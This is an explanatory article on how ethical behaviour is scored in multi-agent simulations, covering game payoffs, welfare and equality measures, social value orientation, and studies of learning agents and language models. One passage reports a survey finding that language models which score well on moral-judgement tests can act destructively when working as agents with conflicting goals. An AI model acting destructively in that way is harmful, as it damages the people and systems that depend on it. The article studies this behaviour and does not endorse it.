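# Quantifying ethical behaviour in multi-agent simulations

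## Simulated agents, payoffs and the four measures

A multi-agent simulation is a computer model in which several programs, called agents, interact. In each round every agent chooses an action, the model computes the combined result, and each agent receives a payoff, a number that may stand for apples collected, units of health or points in a game. A simulation may last one round or thousands, with payoffs accumulating across rounds. Researchers have used these payoffs to judge how ethically artificial agents behave. They measure how much an agent gains, how much the others gain, the total gain and how evenly it is distributed, and some researchers combine the four measures into a single ethical score.

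Agents differ in how they choose their actions. The simplest follow a fixed rule, such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then repeats its partner's previous move. Learning agents start without a rule. *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) describes agents that keep a table estimating the reward that will follow each action in each situation. After every round, the agent adjusts the estimate towards the reward it received, and over time it settles on the action with the higher estimate. This process of trial and error guided by a numerical reward is called reinforcement learning.

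A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can play a game without being trained on it by reading a description of the situation and writing down a choice. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) gives the model the role of head of a technology company, which can either respect or violate users' privacy when it trains its product on their data. A rival company has the same choice. If only one company violates privacy, it gains 75% of the new users. If both do, watchdogs notice and the market shrinks.

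In *Evolutionary Ethics in Agent Societies*, Spronck and Berendsen (2009) let artificial agents breed to find out whether natural selection could produce moral behaviour, so they needed a criterion for saying that a population had become ethical. Engineers also need a score, because a learning algorithm must have something to maximise. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) added the rewards of others and a preference for equal shares to what its agents learned from. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) fine-tuned the language model GPT-4o on the choices that were best according to economic formulas for self-interested and for moral preferences.

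The newest use is comparing models. Backmann and colleagues tested nine language models in games with a moral story attached and found cooperation rates from 7.9% for Qwen-3-235B-A22B to 76.3% for GPT-4o-mini. Without the story, GPT-4o-mini cooperated only 32.8% of the time, so the rate depends on the setting as well as the model.

### Three small games

Much of the argument about ethical scores can be worked through using games in which two agents simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Tennant and colleagues use the three games below. Each pair of numbers lists the judged agent's payoff first.

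| Game | Both cooperate | Judged agent cooperates, other defects | Judged agent defects, other cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | 5, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 5, 5 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

All three games are social dilemmas, in which what is best for the individual can conflict with what is best for the group. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting always yields 1 more than cooperating: 4 rather than 3 if the other player cooperates, and 2 rather than 1 if the other defects. But two defectors get only 2 each, while two cooperators get 3 each. The game involves both the temptation to exploit a cooperator, which Tennant and colleagues call greed, and the risk of cooperating with a defector, which they call fear.

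The Volunteer's Dilemma, also called Chicken, involves only greed. Suppose a street has no electricity and somebody has to ring the company. Each resident would rather leave the call to a neighbour (a payoff of 5 rather than 4), but if nobody else will ring, ringing is better than sitting in the dark (2 rather than 1). The Stag Hunt involves only fear. Two hunters who trust each other catch a stag and get 5 each, the best payoff in the game, but a hunter who doubts the partner hunts a hare instead.

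This Prisoner's Dilemma can be described more simply as a donation game. Each agent starts with 2. An agent that cooperates loses 1 and the other agent receives 2. Defecting changes neither agent's total. Two cooperators therefore end with 2 − 1 + 2 = 3 each, and two defectors end with 2 each. If only one agent cooperates, it ends with 2 − 1 = 1 and its partner with 2 + 2 = 4. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* gives the example of John and Bill, who each produce a blood factor that the other lacks. The donor loses less by donating than the recipient gains.

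In the standard donation game, which LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) analyse in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, a cooperator incurs a cost c to give the other player a larger benefit b, and mutual defection gives both players 0. Here c is 1, b is 2, and 2 is added to every payoff, which doesn't change which action gives the higher payoff. *Matrix games between full siblings in Mendelian populations* also adds a constant to every payoff, to avoid negative values, and this leaves the game-theoretical predictions unchanged. The Prisoner's Dilemma in *CoopEval*, a benchmark of language models by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), is the same game as the one here with every payoff lower by 1.

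Not every social dilemma allows this reading. LaPorte and colleagues state a condition that donation games satisfy: the payoff for mutual cooperation plus the payoff for mutual defection must equal the sum of the two payoffs when one agent cooperates and the other defects. The Prisoner's Dilemma above meets this condition, since 3 + 2 = 4 + 1. The Volunteer's Dilemma does not, since 4 + 1 ≠ 5 + 2, and neither does the Stag Hunt, since 5 + 2 ≠ 4 + 1.

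The Prisoner's Dilemma is the only one of the three games in which an observer can tell how a cooperative act changed both payoffs without knowing what the other agent chose. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, switching from defection to cooperation lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2 if the other cooperates, but raises the agent's by 1 and the other's by 4 if the other defects. In the Stag Hunt, the two cases are reversed, so the switch raises both payoffs if the other cooperates and lowers the agent's own if the other defects.

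Cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by the same amount whatever its partner does, which also makes average payoffs in long games easy to calculate. If the judged agent cooperates in a fraction p of rounds and its partner in a fraction q, the agent averages 2 − p + 2q per round, regardless of the order of their moves. For example, if the agent cooperates in 80% of rounds and its partner in 50%, the agent averages 2 − 0.8 + 1 = 2.2 per round and the partner averages 2 − 0.5 + 1.6 = 3.1.

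### The four measures

Self-gain is the payoff, or change in payoff, of the agent being judged. Other-gain is the same quantity summed over all the other agents. Total welfare is the sum of all agents' payoffs. Equality is how evenly payoffs are distributed, usually measured as one minus the Gini coefficient. The Gini coefficient measures inequality using the differences between every pair of payoffs, and it is 0 when all payoffs are equal.

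Take the cell of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which the judged agent cooperates and the other defects, with payoffs 1 and 4. Self-gain is 1, other-gain is 4 and total welfare is 5. For equality, compare each agent with the other: the gap is 3 in both directions, which makes 6. The Gini coefficient divides this by twice the number of agents times the total, here 2 × 2 × 5 = 20. The result is 0.3, and equality is 0.7. (Tennant and colleagues use a two-agent variation that divides the gap by the sum, 3/5, so on their scale the same cell has an equality of 0.4.)

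Those figures describe the outcome. To measure the effect of the agent's choice, an observer has to compare them with the alternative. If the judged agent had defected too, both agents would have received 2. Compared with that, cooperating gives it a self-gain of −1 and an other-gain of +2, raises total welfare by 1 and lowers equality from 1 to 0.7. A study needs to state which reading it uses, because self-gain in this cell is positive under the first and negative under the second.

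All four are outcome measures, meaning they use only payoffs. An act measure, such as the share of rounds in which an agent cooperated, uses the agent's choices instead.

### Acts, agents and societies

A score may describe a single act, one agent's record over time, or a whole society. Spronck and Berendsen label each theft or gift by whom it benefits and whom it harms, then average the labels to describe the society. Backmann and colleagues give each model a morality score, which is the fraction of rounds in which it cooperated or, in a game with graded contributions, the average share of its endowment that it contributed to the common pool. *Ethics, Prosperity and Society*, by Hegde, Agarwal and Rao, scores each agent by its reputation, which is the average of the other agents' opinions of it. Each opinion is a number between 0 and 1 that goes up after a donation and down by more after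 a theft.

Measures of a society combine the results of all its agents. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, studied agents that gather apples from a shared orchard, where apples regrow faster when more are left nearby. They separately measured total reward, equality, sustainability (how late in the game the agents were still collecting) and peace (how little time agents spent knocked out of play). *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) also reports separate figures for the share of cooperators, average resources and the Gini coefficient.

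Measures of a society cannot simply be applied to its individual members. An agent that always cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma behaves the same way whatever its partner does, but the pair has total welfare 6 and equality 1 if the partner cooperates, and total welfare 5 and equality 0.7 if the partner defects. In the orchard, agents could fire a beam that removed a rival for 25 steps. During training, they first stripped the orchard bare, then learned to shoot one another over the remaining apples. This left fewer agents harvesting at any moment, so the orchard recovered and total reward rose, even though a score based on individual acts would have fallen.

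The gap takes another form with language models. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma on the same networks as an earlier experiment with people. It assesses the overall level of cooperation separately from the behaviour of individual agents and, as its title indicates, finds fidelity only in the former. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, go further and argue that societies of AI agents need study in their own right, because collective behaviour cannot be reliably inferred from the individuals. They would not call two or three negotiating agents a society, but researchers, including Tennant and colleagues, routinely apply group measures to pairs.

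### Training reward and evaluation measure

The reward a learning agent receives can differ from the measures observers use to evaluate it. The orchard agents learned only from the apples they collected themselves. Observers also measured equality and peace, but the agents never received those figures. In team games, where all agents share one reward, that reward is also the measure. According to *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023), the shared reward, or the equivalent win rate, is the only metric available in such games.

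In work on moral agents, Tennant and colleagues replaced the game payoff with various "moral" rewards, then measured total welfare, equality and the minimum payoff. One of the rewards, the sum of both agents' payoffs, was the same formula as total welfare. A high score on a formula that the agent trained on is evidence that training worked, but it is evidence of ethical behaviour only if the formula is a good account of ethics. Training on a measure also does not guarantee a high score on it. The agents rewarded for equality produced less of it than agents rewarded for cooperating, because their learning had not settled by the end of some runs. Wei and colleagues trained agents on a blend of own reward, others' reward and fairness but judged the results by collective reward and equity separately, so readers can at least see which of the two improved.

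When the agent is a language model that is not retrained between rounds, the payoffs are only words in its instructions. Backmann and colleagues gave their models no explicit goal, so a model that earned little had not failed at an assigned task.

### From artificial morality to language models

The field grew out of tournaments. Around 1980, Robert Axelrod invited experts in decision theory and game theory to submit programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and tit-for-tat did well enough to become famous. In *Artificial Morality* (1992), the philosopher Peter Danielson built "moral robots" that did better than amoral competitors in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. Hegde and colleagues credit him with coining the term "artificial morality". In a later encyclopedia entry, also called *Artificial Morality*, he recalls that early researchers expected ethics to solve problems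 considered impossible in game theory, such as cooperation in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Later authors expected less from ethics. Danielson also repeats a standard complaint that the assumptions in simulations are hard for critics to find.

By 1984 Axelrod had introduced evolution by putting his tournament results through a simulation in which the more successful strategies spread. His later work also let strategies mutate. In the 1990s Brian Skyrms ran simulations in which agents with different ways of bargaining competed to spread, and Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell built "artificial societies" from simple local rules. Spronck and Berendsen built on Epstein and Axtell's model in 2009. According to Danielson, such work commonly raised the standing of reciprocity and fairness at the expense of plain altruism, which does not solve the usual dilemmas on its own. In 2020 Hegde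 and colleagues complained that earlier studies had either built ethics into the agents or used it to evaluate them, but not both, and they tried to do both in one model.

Perolat and colleagues used learning agents to show that group measures could track behaviour that nobody had programmed. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), a study of language models that share a renewable resource, follows them in reporting several measures, arguing that no single one can track the state of such a system. The same year, Tennant and co-workers applied their earlier moral rewards to language models, but *MoralReason* (2025) argues that their training and test games were too similar to show that the models' learning generalises.

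Tewolde and colleagues tested six language models in four social dilemmas and found that all of them defect when the game has a single round, with or without step-by-step reasoning. The models did cooperate when they could sign contracts or hand the decision to a mediator, and they mostly justified this at least partly by self-interest. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models that score well on tests of moral judgement can still act destructively when they work as agents with conflicting goals, and concludes that no single benchmark score captures both judgement and behaviour.

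## Gain to self, gain to others and total gain

The crudest way to judge an act by its payoffs is to record only the signs of the gains, not their sizes. Klaus Jaffe set out such a scheme in *Altruism, altruistic punishment and social investment* (2004). He complained that computer scientists, economists, philosophers and biologists all used the word "altruism" differently, but a simulation needs a precise meaning. He defined it by the costs and benefits to the altruist and to society. Spronck and Berendsen adopted his classes, writing I for the benefit to the acting agent and S for the benefit to society.

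| | Society does not lose (S ≥ 0) | Society loses (S < 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Actor does not lose (I ≥ 0) | Social investment | Destructive egoism |
| Actor loses (I < 0) | True altruism | Destructive behaviour |

Zero falls on the favourable side of both lines, so an act that changes nothing at all is a social investment.

### Four classes in a grid world

Spronck and Berendsen's world is a grid of 30 × 30 cells. It starts with 200 agents and food in 1% of the cells, and in each round new food appears in about 6% of them. Agents lose 10 units of health per round and die when their health runs out or after 100 rounds. Each agent has between five and seven rules that determine its actions in given situations. For example, a rule may make an agent steal whenever the nearest agent is younger than 10 rounds and its own health is below 20.

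An agent can wander at random, forage by going to food it can see and collecting up to 20 units, steal 25 units of health from another agent, or share by giving away a quarter of its own health. Agents at least 18 rounds old with at least 50 units of health can breed. Their child receives a quarter of each parent's health and a mixture of their rules, with a 2% chance of mutation, so rules that help agents survive and breed tend to spread.

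Spronck and Berendsen gave each type of action a permanent label instead of calculating S and I for each act. Wandering and foraging are social investment, stealing is destructive egoism and sharing is true altruism. They left out destructive behaviour because it would hinder the evolution of societies. A society's "common moral sense" is the mix of labels over the last 5,000 of 20,000 rounds, counting only agents that reached breeding age and ignoring actions that make up less than 1% of the total. To count as ethical, the mix should not include destructive egoism or destructive behaviour. They also hoped it would include some true altruism.

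The simulations used four agent designs, some in several versions. The figures are percentages of all actions, averaged over 20 runs, and wandering makes up the rest.

| Agent design | Forage | Steal | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 53.6 | 45.9 | 0.2 |
| Family, with parental instinct | 69.5 | 29.3 | 0.8 |
| Family, 900 agents, stealing removed | 82.1 | – | 15.5 |
| Memory of other agents | 62.4 | 36.5 | 0.4 |
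| Reputation, ordinary | 62.3 | 35.0 | 0.2 |
| Reputation, one gift makes an agent friendly for life | 55.7 | 37.8 | 3.7 |
| Reputation, one theft makes an agent hostile for life | 70.3 | 20.0 | 0.2 |

Nearly half of the basic agents' actions were thefts. Agents did not punish thieves, and recipients did not remember gifts, so they did not repay them. When Spronck and Berendsen made food more plentiful, theft increased.

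In the family design, newborn agents were too weak to survive without help, and all 20 societies died out within 150 rounds. Spronck and Berendsen then added a parental instinct, which made an agent with no applicable rule give health to its child. The societies survived, but the instinctive gifts didn't count as sharing because they weren't part of the evolved rules, so the same transfer of health counted as altruism only if it had evolved. Sharing reached 15.5% only when they removed the instinct and the option of stealing and started with an agent in every cell. Only 20 of 2,000 such societies survived, so the figure comes from the 1% in which parents happened to feed their children.

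Memory and ordinary reputation reduced theft without producing more gifts. Friendliness for life raised sharing to 3.7%, but the standard deviation between runs was 4.2 points. Hostility for life reduced theft to 20%, the lowest level in any design that allowed theft, and under the surviving rules, agents robbed those with a hostile reputation. Robbing a known thief might enforce a norm, but it has the same label as robbing a child. Foraging also has a fixed label, even though food that one agent eats is no longer available to a hungrier neighbour.

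### Nine classes in a simulated city

*The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (Li, Jia and Zhao, 2025) calculates the gains from each act. It places 225 language-model agents in a city of nine blocks, each with room for 50 residents. The design is based on the work of the economist Thomas Schelling, who showed how simple individual motives can produce a segregated city.

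At each step an agent can stay or move, and its payoff depends only on the fraction ρ of places occupied in its block. Each resident receives 2ρ when the block is at most half full and 1.5 − ρ when it is fuller. A block with 25 residents is half full and gives each of them the maximum payoff of 1. With 26 residents the payoff is 0.98 and with 24 it is 0.96, so one resident too many lowers it less than one too few. This gives agents a reason to leave sparse blocks for crowded ones, even though the total payoff is highest, at 225, when every block has 25 residents.

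Li and colleagues sorted each action by what it did to the mover's payoff and to the total:

| | Total rises | Total unchanged | Total falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mover gains | Win-Win | Neutral Self-Gain | Selfish Gain |
| Mover's payoff unchanged | Costless Altruism | Futile Move | Inadvertent Sabotage |
| Mover loses | Altruistic Sacrifice | Pointless Self-Harm | Lose-Lose |

They concluded that there are two kinds of model. The "altruistic optimizers", Gemini-2.5-pro, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, always reached the best possible total. More than half of the actions by Gemini-2.5-pro and DeepSeek-R1 were costless altruism or altruistic sacrifice. The "adaptive egoists", o1-mini, o3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse. o3-mini lowered the total at no cost to itself in 54.5% of its actions, and its city ended with 85.6% of the best total. A message board where agents could post and like suggestions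 raised o1-mini's altruistic actions from 0.3% to 2.7% and its final total from 85.6% to 93.4% of the best. The board made almost no difference to the total in o3-mini's city.

One DeepSeek-R1 agent moved even though its own payoff would fall from 0.98 to 0.96. The figures in its log fit a move from a block of 26 to a block of 23. The 25 agents it left behind gained 0.02 each, and the 23 it joined gained 0.04 each. The other agents gained a total of 0.50 + 0.92 = 1.42, so the total gain was 1.40 after subtracting the mover's loss of 0.02.

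The paper's example of selfish gain is less convincing. An o1-mini agent reported that moving would raise its payoff from 0.96 to 0.98 while the total fell by 1.44. Under the study's formula, that fall fits a move from a block of 24 residents to one that already had 26. But the agent's arrival would raise that to 27, where the payoff is 0.96, so the agent gained nothing. It had apparently calculated its new payoff from the density before its move. Under the study's table, the move is inadvertent sabotage, although both this and selfish gain count towards the reported share of "egoistic actions".

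Li and colleagues describe these tendencies as intrinsic to the models, which goes further than the evidence supports. Every version of the instructions described the collective reward, and the main version asked the model to consider both rewards when giving its reasons. The percentages for Gemini-2.5-pro without the message board are all multiples of one thirteenth, so they may come from as few as 13 actions. Qwen2.5-7B, supposedly an egoist, took no egoistic actions without the board; a third of its actions were win-win and a third were lose-lose.

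### Who belongs to "society"?

In a grid-world theft, the thief gains 25 units of health, the victim loses 25 and the total stays the same. If "society" includes the thief, S is 0 and I is 25, so theft counts as a social investment. In the nine-class table it is neutral self-gain. A gift of 25 units becomes pointless self-harm, even though the recipient gains as much as the giver loses.

Spronck and Berendsen avoid this result because they fixed the labels in advance. They give no formula for S, but they call theft destructive egoism because it harms the victim and benefits only the thief. That makes sense if S covers everyone except the actor. Li and colleagues give a formula that adds up the payoffs of all 225 agents, including the mover.

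The table below applies both readings to six acts. The first three use the quantities from the grid world, assuming the giver has 100 units of health. The fourth is cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the last two are invented.

| Act | Self-gain | Other-gain | Change in total | Jaffe's class if society is everyone | Jaffe's class if society is the others | Nine-class label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
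| Foraging | +20 | 0 | +20 | Social investment | Social investment | Win-Win |
| Theft | +25 | −25 | 0 | Social investment | Destructive egoism | Neutral Self-Gain |
| Gift | −25 | +25 | 0 | True altruism | True altruism | Pointless Self-Harm |
| Cooperation | −1 | +2 | +1 | True altruism | True altruism | Altruistic Sacrifice |
| Wasteful gift | −2 | +1 | −1 | Destructive behaviour | True altruism | Lose-Lose |
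| Profitable theft | +2 | −1 | +1 | Social investment | Destructive egoism | Win-Win |

Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is classified the same way on both readings because the other player gains more than the cooperator loses. A researcher who tested a classification only on that game would never notice the problem.

"Win-Win" is a misleading name, since only the mover has to gain. Suppose an agent lives alone in one of Li and colleagues' blocks and moves to a block of 25. Its payoff rises from 0.04 to 0.98, and its 25 new neighbours lose 0.02 each, or 0.5 together. The total still rises by 0.44, so the move counts as win-win. Moves that leave the total unchanged may also be common. The classes reported for o1-mini without the message board account for only 29.3% of its actions. The other 71% or so belong in the middle column, which the table of results leaves out.

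Jaffe himself had included the donor in the total two years before he published the four classes. *An economic analysis of altruism* (Jaffe, 2002) compares the cost K to a donor with the benefit A to the recipient. A gift is dissipative if K is greater than A, "equitative" if they are equal and synergistic if K is smaller. Jaffe asked 127 scientists at international meetings whether more widespread altruism would make society better off in aggregate economic terms, and 97.6% said yes.

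He then simulated agents that gathered resources and, when they met a sufficiently poorer agent, gave it part of the difference in wealth. In randomly chosen settings, he found no case in which equitative gifts made the society richer than one without gifts. Dissipative gifts did even worse. Total wealth rose only when gifts were synergistic or when generosity made others more likely to rescue the giver from danger. *The Wealth of Nations* (2017) repeats the conclusion that a society's total wealth grows only if its members create or add value.

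Moving 25 units from one agent to another in an equitative gift adds nothing to the sum, so any increase in the sum has to come from what the agents do afterwards. Jaffe was right that the 127 scientists had no proof for their answer. But a gift that keeps a poor agent alive still benefits that agent, and the sum doesn't measure that benefit.

Other modellers define altruists by their concern for total gain. In *Giant catalytic effect of altruists in Schelling's segregation model* (2018), egoists move if doing so raises their own utility, and altruists move if it raises overall utility. The altruists in *Modeling Responsible Elite* (2019), a simulation of voting, support only proposals that increase society's total capital. Neither kind of altruist would make or support a pure transfer to someone in need, because it would not raise the total. Even so, in a voting society of 201 agents, five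 altruists went bankrupt much faster than the members of an entirely selfish society.

The change in total welfare is the sum of self-gain and other-gain, so any two of these values determine the third. *Non-equilibrium time-dependent solution to discrete choice with social interactions* (2021) splits the effect of an agent's decision on global utility in this way, into the agent's own change and the change for the rest of the population. The signs of two values don't always determine the sign of the third, because when the actor and the total both gain, the others may have gained or lost. Studies that classify acts by sign therefore have to record other-gain separately from total welfare.

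### Motives and angles

Classifying by sign also groups a gift of one apple with a gift of everything the giver owns. Social psychologists have a finer method, which starts from what a person is trying to maximise. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) takes this method from Harold Kelley and John Thibaut's interdependence theory. According to the theory, people in a game first transform the payoffs in the rules according to how much they care about their own result and other people's, then act on the transformed payoffs.

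Cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma raises the joint payoff, but it lowers the agent's own payoff by 1 and reduces its lead over the other agent by 3. An agent that wants to maximise its own gain or its lead will therefore defect, while one that wants to maximise the other's gain or the joint gain will cooperate. Each choice has two possible motives, and an observer cannot distinguish them from the choice alone.

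The Stag Hunt can separate self-interest from rivalry. If its partner is sure to hunt the stag, a self-interested agent does the same, because it gets 5 from the stag and only 4 from the hare. A rival hunts the hare to finish 3 ahead instead of level. The wasteful gift, in which the agent gives up 2 so that the other receives 1, could separate concern for the other's gain from concern for the total gain. Only an agent that cares solely about the other's gain would give it.

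Social value orientation, or SVO, places these motives on a single scale. Collins, Houghton and Ajmeri (2023), in *Social Value Orientation and Integral Emotions in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe the usual version, in which each orientation is a point on a circle. The horizontal position is the weight on the agent's own payoff and the vertical position is the weight on the payoffs of others. For an angle θ, the agent maximises

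cos θ × own payoff + sin θ × others' payoff.

At 0° an agent cares only about itself, at 90° only about others, and at 45° equally about both. Below 0° it is competitive and wants others to have less.

The angle determines how much the agent will give up for someone else's benefit. At 30° the weights are about 0.87 and 0.50, so cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma is worth −0.87 + 2 × 0.50 = 0.13, and the agent cooperates. At 20° it would defect. It switches where tan θ equals its own loss divided by the other agent's gain, here 1/2, which gives 26.6°. The agent makes a pure gift only above 45°, and the wasteful gift only above 63.4°.

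McKee and colleagues brought SVO into reinforcement learning, but they used the angle to describe how rewards are distributed. The angle is the arctangent of the other players' average reward divided by the agent's own reward. If an agent receives 8 and four others receive 3, 5, 7 and 9, the others average 6, so the ratio is 0.75 and the angle is 36.9°. Each agent has a target angle and learns from its own reward minus a penalty proportional to the distance between the actual angle and the target. In this example, an agent with a target of 45° would be 8.1° away.

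The two versions can lead to different actions at the same angle. On the circle, an agent at 45° cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma whatever the other player does, because cooperating always raises the joint payoff. In McKee and colleagues' version, exploiting a cooperator gives payoffs of 4 and 1, an angle of 14°, so a large enough penalty makes the agent prefer mutual cooperation. Against a defector, however, the agent does better by defecting too, because it gets 2 rather than 1 and meets its target, since payoffs of 2 and 2 make an angle of 45° just as 3 and 3 do. The formula makes it prefer equal shares rather than a high total. It also makes an agent with a target of 0° slightly spiteful, because any reward to others takes it further from the target.

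McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, which played two games in groups of five. In HarvestPatch, apples grow in separate patches, and a patch never recovers once an agent has eaten its last apple. In Cleanup, apples grow only if agents leave the orchard to clean a polluted river. The totals and equality scores below are averages over several populations.

| Population | HarvestPatch total | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup total | Cleanup equality |
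|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 587.6 | 0.90 | −9.9 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 665.9 | 0.97 | 1.1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,552.7 | 0.29 | 563.8 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,167.9 | 0.76 | 1,938.5 | 0.87 |

Populations of only altruists produced much more than populations of selfish agents, but most of the reward went to a few members. Every agent wanted others to have the apples, but someone still had to collect them, so most agents served the group while a minority specialised in collecting. Kelley and Thibaut had noticed a similar difficulty in two-person games, where if one player acts for the other's benefit, the other often does better by following their own interests.

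McKee and colleagues therefore also compared the median agent's reward, which was higher in the mixed populations, at 27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup. They had chosen the penalty strength that gave the highest total among all-altruist populations, which favoured those populations, but the mixed groups still did better in Cleanup. Within mixed groups, agents with higher target angles cleaned more of the river and were more likely to leave the last apple in a patch, though agents generally behaved somewhat more selfishly than their targets implied.

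Collins and colleagues used the circle in a trading game in which two agents on a small board exchange coloured chips that they need to reach a goal. Some agents kept the same orientation throughout. Emotional agents instead tried to narrow the gap in payoffs when good results left them satisfied, and to widen it when bad results left them frustrated. In societies with several orientations, the emotional agents' payoffs were significantly more equal but slightly lower in total.

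### Sums, averages and changing populations

Total welfare is a sum, but many studies report an average instead. Both measures rank outcomes the same way when the number of agents is fixed, as in Li and colleagues' city, where a total of 210.4 is an average of 0.935 per agent. In the grid world, agents are born and die, so the total and the average can move in opposite directions.

Suppose two parents with 100 units of health each give 25 to a newborn child. The total is still 200, but the average falls from 100 to 66.7. Now suppose three agents have 100, 100 and 25 units, and one of the healthy agents steals all 25 from the weakest, which dies. The total stays at 225, but the average among the living rises from 75 to 112.5, so the killing is a large improvement by that measure.

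Counting the dead as zeros would remove this effect, because the average would then be 75 both before and after the theft. But the sum has a problem too, because it can favour a crowded society of poor agents. Two hundred agents with 60 units each have 12,000 in total, more than 100 agents with 110 each, but the average is higher in the smaller society. Philosophers call this the disagreement between total and average utilitarianism, and reporting only one of the two figures for a simulation with births means taking a side in it.

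How agents rank can also depend on whether a study reports payoff per round lived or total lifetime payoff. An agent that earns 4 per round for 50 rounds has a higher average than one that earns 3 per round for 100 rounds, but a lower lifetime total (200 against 300).

It also matters whether the payoff is a stock or a flow. Jaffe measures a stock, the wealth that agents hold at the end of the simulation, while McKee and colleagues add up a flow, the rewards that agents receive during an episode of 1,000 steps. Health in the grid world is also a stock. Adding it up over ten rounds gives 1,000 for an agent whose health stays at 100, which makes sense only if being healthy for another round is itself a benefit.

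Learning agents often use a discounted total, in which later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 100 steps away is worth about 37% of an immediate one. An agent trained this way may strip a patch of apples even when preserving it would give a higher undiscounted total.

### Does self-gain belong in an ethical score?

An ethical egoist, who holds that people ought to pursue their own good, would score an act by self-gain alone. A utilitarian would score it by the change in the total, which counts the actor's gain the same as anyone else's. An altruist would score it by other-gain. In the table of six acts, the egoist would rank the theft highest, the utilitarian foraging and the altruist the gift.

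Ethical egoism is a claim about what people should do, and it is easy to confuse with a psychological claim about why they act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* examines the psychological claim that all human motivation is ultimately self-interested. If that were true, nobody could act purely from duty, and on Kant's account no conduct would have true moral worth, but it wouldn't follow that selfish conduct is right. Payoffs can't show whether all motivation is self-interested, since an agent may give something away for many reasons.

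The egoist's score has little use in a simulation. A standard learning agent already maximises its own payoff, so the score would only measure how well it had learned, and an agent that got better at stealing could count as more ethical.

Leaving out self-gain has more appeal. Few people would give an agent moral credit for foraging to feed itself, which adds 20 to total gain but nothing to other-gain. But if two agents each make the wasteful gift to the other, each gives up 2 and receives 1. The altruist's score is +1 for each act, although both agents end up 1 poorer. The egoist's score has the same defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it rewards both agents for defecting. The utilitarian's score avoids both mistakes because, when each act has a fixed effect on both payoffs, as in these examples, its scores for all the acts add up to the change in total welfare.

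The drawback is that utilitarians approve of the profitable theft, in which the thief gains 2 and the victim loses 1. Many would reply that real thefts also cause fear and retaliation, but a simulation includes those effects only if somebody has programmed them or agents have learned to retaliate. Self-gain has a smaller role in Spronck and Berendsen's criterion, which lets agents benefit themselves as long as society doesn't lose. A society that only forages would therefore pass, and the altruism Spronck and Berendsen hoped for would be welcome but not required.

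Another option is to count self-gain against an agent, on the view that a real altruist must make a sacrifice. Jaffe requires a sacrifice, and calls the transaction business if the donor eventually gets back more than it gave. Li and colleagues likewise look for an immediate loss, because cooperation in repeated games can be a selfish long-term strategy. This requirement has the odd consequence that a generous agent stops counting as an altruist when its neighbours are generous in return. Its classification then depends on their behaviour and on how long the simulation runs.

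Suppose two agents each provide 10 units of benefit to others, but one loses 1 unit by doing so and the other loses 9. An altruist who counts only gain to others ranks them equally. A utilitarian prefers the first because the total gain is 8 units higher, and someone who admires sacrifice prefers the second. These views give self-gain zero, positive and negative weight respectively, and anyone who designs an ethical score has to choose among them.

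## Equality and the position of the worst off

Total welfare is 8 whether two agents receive 4 each or one of them receives everything. Most simulation studies measure this difference with the Gini coefficient. For N agents, it is

G = sum of the gaps between every agent and every other ÷ (2 × N × total payoff),

and equality is 1 − G. The sum includes each pair twice, once from each side. Perolat and colleagues used this formula for their orchard. So does *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), a study of language models that share a resource when some have more power than others.

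Suppose four agents have payoffs of 1, 2, 3 and 6. The six gaps between them are 1, 2, 5, 1, 4 and 3, which add up to 16, or 32 when each pair counts twice. The total payoff is 12, so the divisor is 2 × 4 × 12 = 96. The Gini coefficient is 32/96 = 0.33 and equality is 0.67.

For two agents with payoffs a and b, Tennant and colleagues use a shorter form:

equality = 1 − |a − b| ÷ (a + b).

This formula's divisor is half that of the general formula, which is why payoffs of 4 and 1 scored 0.4 on it earlier but score 0.7 on the general formula.

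### Choices that change the number

If one of the four agents takes all 12 units, the gaps add up to 72 and the Gini coefficient is 72/96 = 0.75, even though this is the most unequal distribution possible. The coefficient's maximum is (N − 1)/N, which is 0.5 for two agents and 0.92 for twelve. When one agent takes everything, equality is therefore 0.5 in a group of two and 0.08 in a group of twelve.

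Wei and colleagues avoid this by dividing by N − 1 instead of N, so equality is 0 whenever one agent has everything. For two agents, their formula is the same as Tennant and colleagues' short form. For the group of four above, it lowers equality from 0.67 to 0.56. However, the corrected Gini coefficient can change when groups are merged, even if nobody's payoff changes. Merging two identical pairs, each with payoffs of 1 and 4, leaves the plain coefficient at 0.3 but lowers the corrected one from 0.6 to 0.4.

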